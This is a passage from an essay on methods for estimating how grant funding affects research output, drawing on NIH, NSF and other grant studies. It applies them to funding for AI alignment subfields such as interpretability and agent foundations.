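The analyst also has to decide how long to wait before measuring a grant's effects. According to *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact* (2026), about a third of NIH grants produce at least half of their lifetime publications within the first two years. The others take longer, so a test covering only one year would miss much of what the money achieved. Practical uses take even longer, and within ten years only about 20% of NIH grants from the early 1980s had led to research that a patent cited. Since most of the largest alignment grants date from 2026, nobody can properly test their effects before about 2028.

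The dates in funding records are not always accurate enough to show whether funding or progress came first. Coefficient Giving's public list omits several of its largest recent grants, including the one to Resolution, and its totals for past periods sometimes change. Manifund infers that the funder re-dates or reclassifies grants as well as adding new ones. A delay of a few months in listing a grant can reverse the apparent order of events. If a funder approves a grant in March, the recipient publishes a striking paper in June, and the grant appears on a website in October, an analyst relying on the website would conclude that the paper attracted the money.

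The most useful records may be small ones, such as Manifund's *Where regrantors give*. It lists, by quarter, 331 grants made by 22 people whom Manifund has given their own budgets. It also gives the reasons for the grants, so a reader could separate those made for past results from those made for expected results. But the grants total $5.1 million, and people who spend about $15,000 at a time may choose differently from a foundation that spends $160 million.

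### The same researcher before and after

Comparing researchers with their earlier selves removes lasting differences in ability, but not changes that would have happened without the grant. If funded researchers go from two papers a year to four, the grant seems to have added two. But if rejected applicants go from two to three over the same period, perhaps because they gained experience or had better AI tools, the grant probably added only one.

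Saygitov (2014), in *The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists*, used this design to study 190 medical researchers in Russia who competed for grants in 2007. He counted winners' and losers' articles and citations over the five years before the competition and the five years after. He also notes that the results of earlier studies of research grants vary considerably.

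The design still fails if funders can spot people who are about to do well. An applicant with an excellent new idea may write a persuasive application and then a series of good papers, even though their earlier record looks the same as everyone else's. Rejected applicants with similar records are then a poor guide to how the winner would have done without the grant.

*Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* compared British researchers who won an early-career award with unsuccessful applicants, using weights to make the two groups more similar. It found no significant difference in later publications or citations, but winners later received far more research money, especially for projects they led, where the gap was 1.2 standard deviations. The weights can't correct for unrecorded qualities, so some of the gap may reflect the selectors' good judgement.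 If the award caused the rest, early money can attract later money without a significant difference in publications or citations, and a subfield of alignment research could stay well funded in the same way.

For alignment, the obvious place to start is the public grants database of the Long-Term Future Fund, which closed in August 2026. The fund made 100 to 200 grants a year until 2024, many of them to individuals, typically for $10,000 to $150,000. An analyst could collect each recipient's papers and forum posts from before and after the grant. But the database lists only successful applicants, so comparing them with rejected applicants would require private files. Many recipients were also newcomers with no earlier work to compare.

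Sudden losses of funding, such as the collapse of the FTX Future Fund, are another way to test the effect of funding if the money stopped for reasons unrelated to the work it paid for.

### A researcher's gain is not always a subfield's gain

All of these methods measure the effect of funding within an area or on a person. A grantmaker who wonders whether agent foundations could catch up with interpretability needs to know the effect of a much larger budget on a whole subfield, which could be quite different.

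Competition for staff is one reason that comparing funded and unfunded teams can overstate the effect of funding on a subfield. Suppose a subfield has two teams that each produce five papers a year, and one wins a grant and uses it to hire two engineers from the other. The winner now produces seven papers a year and the loser three. Comparing the two teams would suggest that the grant produced four additional papers, but the subfield still produces ten.

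The error can also go the other way, because useful results spread. In the windfall estimates, $10 million for one disease led to about 1.4 additional patents for that disease and 2.2 for others. Azoulay and colleagues point out that they would have missed more than half of the output if they had counted only patents for the funded disease. Similarly, a theorem from agent foundations might help someone design a better evaluation, and a count by subfield would credit the evaluation to the wrong grant. In studies of individuals, a funded scientist's discovery may also help competitors who missed out on funding, which narrows the measured gap between them even though the money has done more good.

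Windfalls also go only to people who have already applied, so nobody can enter an area in response to them. A large budget announced in advance might attract new researchers, which is probably what a neglected subfield needs most. The number who would come has to be estimated separately, and Myers's work on the NIH suggests that established scientists change direction only for large sums.

The size of the funding change also matters. The average area in the NIH study had about $41 million a year, so an extra $10 million increased its funding by about a quarter. Giving agent foundations the budget of interpretability would multiply its funding many times over. The first few million dollars might be enough to hire the only people who know how to do the work, after which returns would fall. Or the subfield might achieve little until it had enough people to check one another's ideas. Studies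 of small, accidental changes in funding can't show which would happen.

Finally, the NIH estimate is an average over many areas and does not show where money works best. Fifteen years after an award, more than 60% of grants from the institute for allergy and infectious diseases had produced research cited in a patent, compared with 20% of grants from the institute for mental health. Azoulay and colleagues caution against using these figures to compare how well the money worked, because inventions are easier to make for some diseases than for others and the institutes fund different kinds of research. Comparing interpretability with agent foundations raises the same difficulty.

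### Which results should count?

Whether funding appears successful can depend on how output is measured, even when the method stays the same. *How Proposal Novelty, Topical Diversity, and Theory-Practice Balance Shape Scholarly Outcomes* (2026) examined education grants from four divisions of the US National Science Foundation. In every division, funded scholars published more after their grants. But their papers did not appear in more heavily cited journals, and in three of the divisions there was strong evidence that citations fell.

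By contrast, *Political Hegemony, Imitation Isomorphism, and Project Familiarity* (2024), a study of 9,501 grants to American social scientists, found that funding increased both output and impact. However, it treats a scholar's standing in the profession as one source of accidental funding. Standing may help scholars win grants, but it would probably bring them more citations even without grants.

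The studies described here measure patents, papers and citations, which are all visible output. If outsiders see 80% of the progress in one subfield but only 20% in another, equally productive grants will seem four times as effective in the first, even if a perfect lottery assigned them. Random selection makes funded and unfunded researchers alike, but it doesn't make their results easier to see. Every one of these studies would count a theorist as a failure if she spent two years showing that a popular approach can't work and wrote only one short note about it.

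Subfields where progress is hard to check need a different outcome measure, and the best is probably later expert judgement. The funder would keep everything that successful and unsuccessful applicants produced, including unpublished notes and accounts of failed attempts. After perhaps five years, experts from rival schools of thought would read the work without being told who wrote it or who had received a grant. They could say whether later research had relied on it, whether it had ruled anything out, and whether someone new to the problem should read it.

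The wait is useful because some disagreements are resolved over time, as happened with sparse autoencoders. Hiding the authors' names would only partly work, because readers in a small subfield often recognise a colleague's ideas and may guess that the more polished work had funding. The organisers could ask the judges to guess who had received a grant and check whether the guesses were more accurate than chance.

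Disagreement between judges makes the measurement noisier, but averaging their ratings helps. If *r* is the typical correlation between two judges' ratings and *n* is the number of judges, the reliability of their average is:

reliability = *n* × *r* ÷ [1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*]

A reliability of 1 would mean that the judges' individual tastes have no effect on the average. In a subfield where two judges' ratings have a correlation of 0.6, five judges give a reliability of 0.88. If the correlation is 0.2, five judges give a reliability of only 0.56, and it takes 30 judges to reach 0.88.

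Five judges would need 910 hours to assess the 91 projects that the grantmaking.ai reviewers endorsed, at two hours per reading, and 30 judges would need 5,460. At $100 an hour, the larger panel would cost about $546,000, more than half of what the round gave away. The expense would be easier to justify for a larger programme, or if several funders shared a panel. If the judges' ratings were uncorrelated, hiring more judges would not help, because the average would not reflect any shared judgement.
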